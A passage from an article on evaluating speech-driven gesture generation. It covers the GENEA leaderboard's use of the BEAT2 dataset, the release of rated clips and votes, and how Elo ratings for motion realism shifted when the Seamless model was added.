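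The survey covers only leading vision and graphics conferences, where GENEA teams had rarely published, so uptake may be higher elsewhere. Some researchers adopt only part of the method. In the medical-interpreter robot study, for example, the researchers nominally followed the 2023 challenge but asked raters directly about fit.

Even the simplest link between studies, a comparison with recorded human motion, has become less common. In the survey, seven of the nine papers from 2023 included one, as did four of the nine from 2024 and three of the eight from 2025. Nagy and colleagues call this trend worrying. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether a system that outperforms the others is nearly lifelike or only the best of a poor group.

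Researchers have practical reasons for not reusing challenge materials. Reviewers expect comparisons with recent systems, which mostly used other datasets. To compare a model trained on BEAT2 with a GENEA entry, a developer has to retrain the model on data with a different skeleton and different speakers. Mismatching also takes more work than asking raters a direct question, and tends to produce less impressive numbers.

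### The leaderboard's answer

The GENEA leaderboard is meant to remove some of these obstacles, partly by using the already popular BEAT2 dataset. With the first benchmark, Nagy and colleagues released five hours of generated motion, more than 750 rendered clips, the rendering script and 16,000 votes. The clip count fits the design, as 108 speech passages for each of six models and the human recordings would make 756 clips.

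Every study on BEAT2 is meant to use the same 108 passages, so a newcomer can compare a system with any model on the leaderboard without rebuilding that model. The GENEA Workshop also plans to let developers submit motion and get the results of a human evaluation free of charge within two to four weeks.

The addition of a seventh model, Seamless, shows how the leaderboard handles newcomers. These are the Elo ratings for motion realism before and after:

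| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human motion | 1133 | 1118 |
| Seamless | | 1112 |
| ConvoFusion | 1102 | 1084 |
| RAG-Gesture | 1088 | 1066 |
| HoloGest | 1084 | 1064 |
| Semantic Gesticulator | 1070 | 1056 |
| AMUSE | 824 | 818 |
| DiffuseStyleGesture | 701 | 684 |

All the old ratings fell, though none of the models had changed. The ratings average 1000 in both columns, and Seamless was rated 112 points above that average, so the other seven had to lose 112 points in total, an average of 16 each. Comparing ConvoFusion's 1102 from the first version with the 1112 for Seamless would suggest a gap of 10 points, but the actual gap is 28.

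The differences between models carry over. Each model's distance from human motion changed by at most 9 points, partly because the organisers collected new votes on the older models. The new model may still have affected how raters voted. They saw only two clips at a time, but the other pairs in their session could influence whether they called a difference slight or clear, and clear answers count double.

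The mismatching scores hardly changed, as expected for a test that compares each system only with itself. However, the new scores include the old votes, so they were bound to stay close to the earlier ones. Seamless scored 75.1%, which was not significantly different from the 73.9% for human motion.

The leaderboard has taken longer to open than its organisers hoped. In 2024 they planned to run new rating studies several times a year. In 2025 GENEA's page for the leaderboard gave both March and June as launch dates, and in November the workshop's description still called it "upcoming". By late 2026 the organisers had published results for seven models and 20,000 votes, and entries to that year's challenge were due to be added.

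The organisers also expect to replace the dataset when a better one appears. That would keep the leaderboard relevant, but the old clips would have different speakers and speech from the new ones, and older models would have to be retrained or dropped. The academic funding covers a limited period, and the organisers warn that they may not be able to evaluate every system if they receive many. If the money runs out, researchers could continue the comparisons themselves with the released clips and code.
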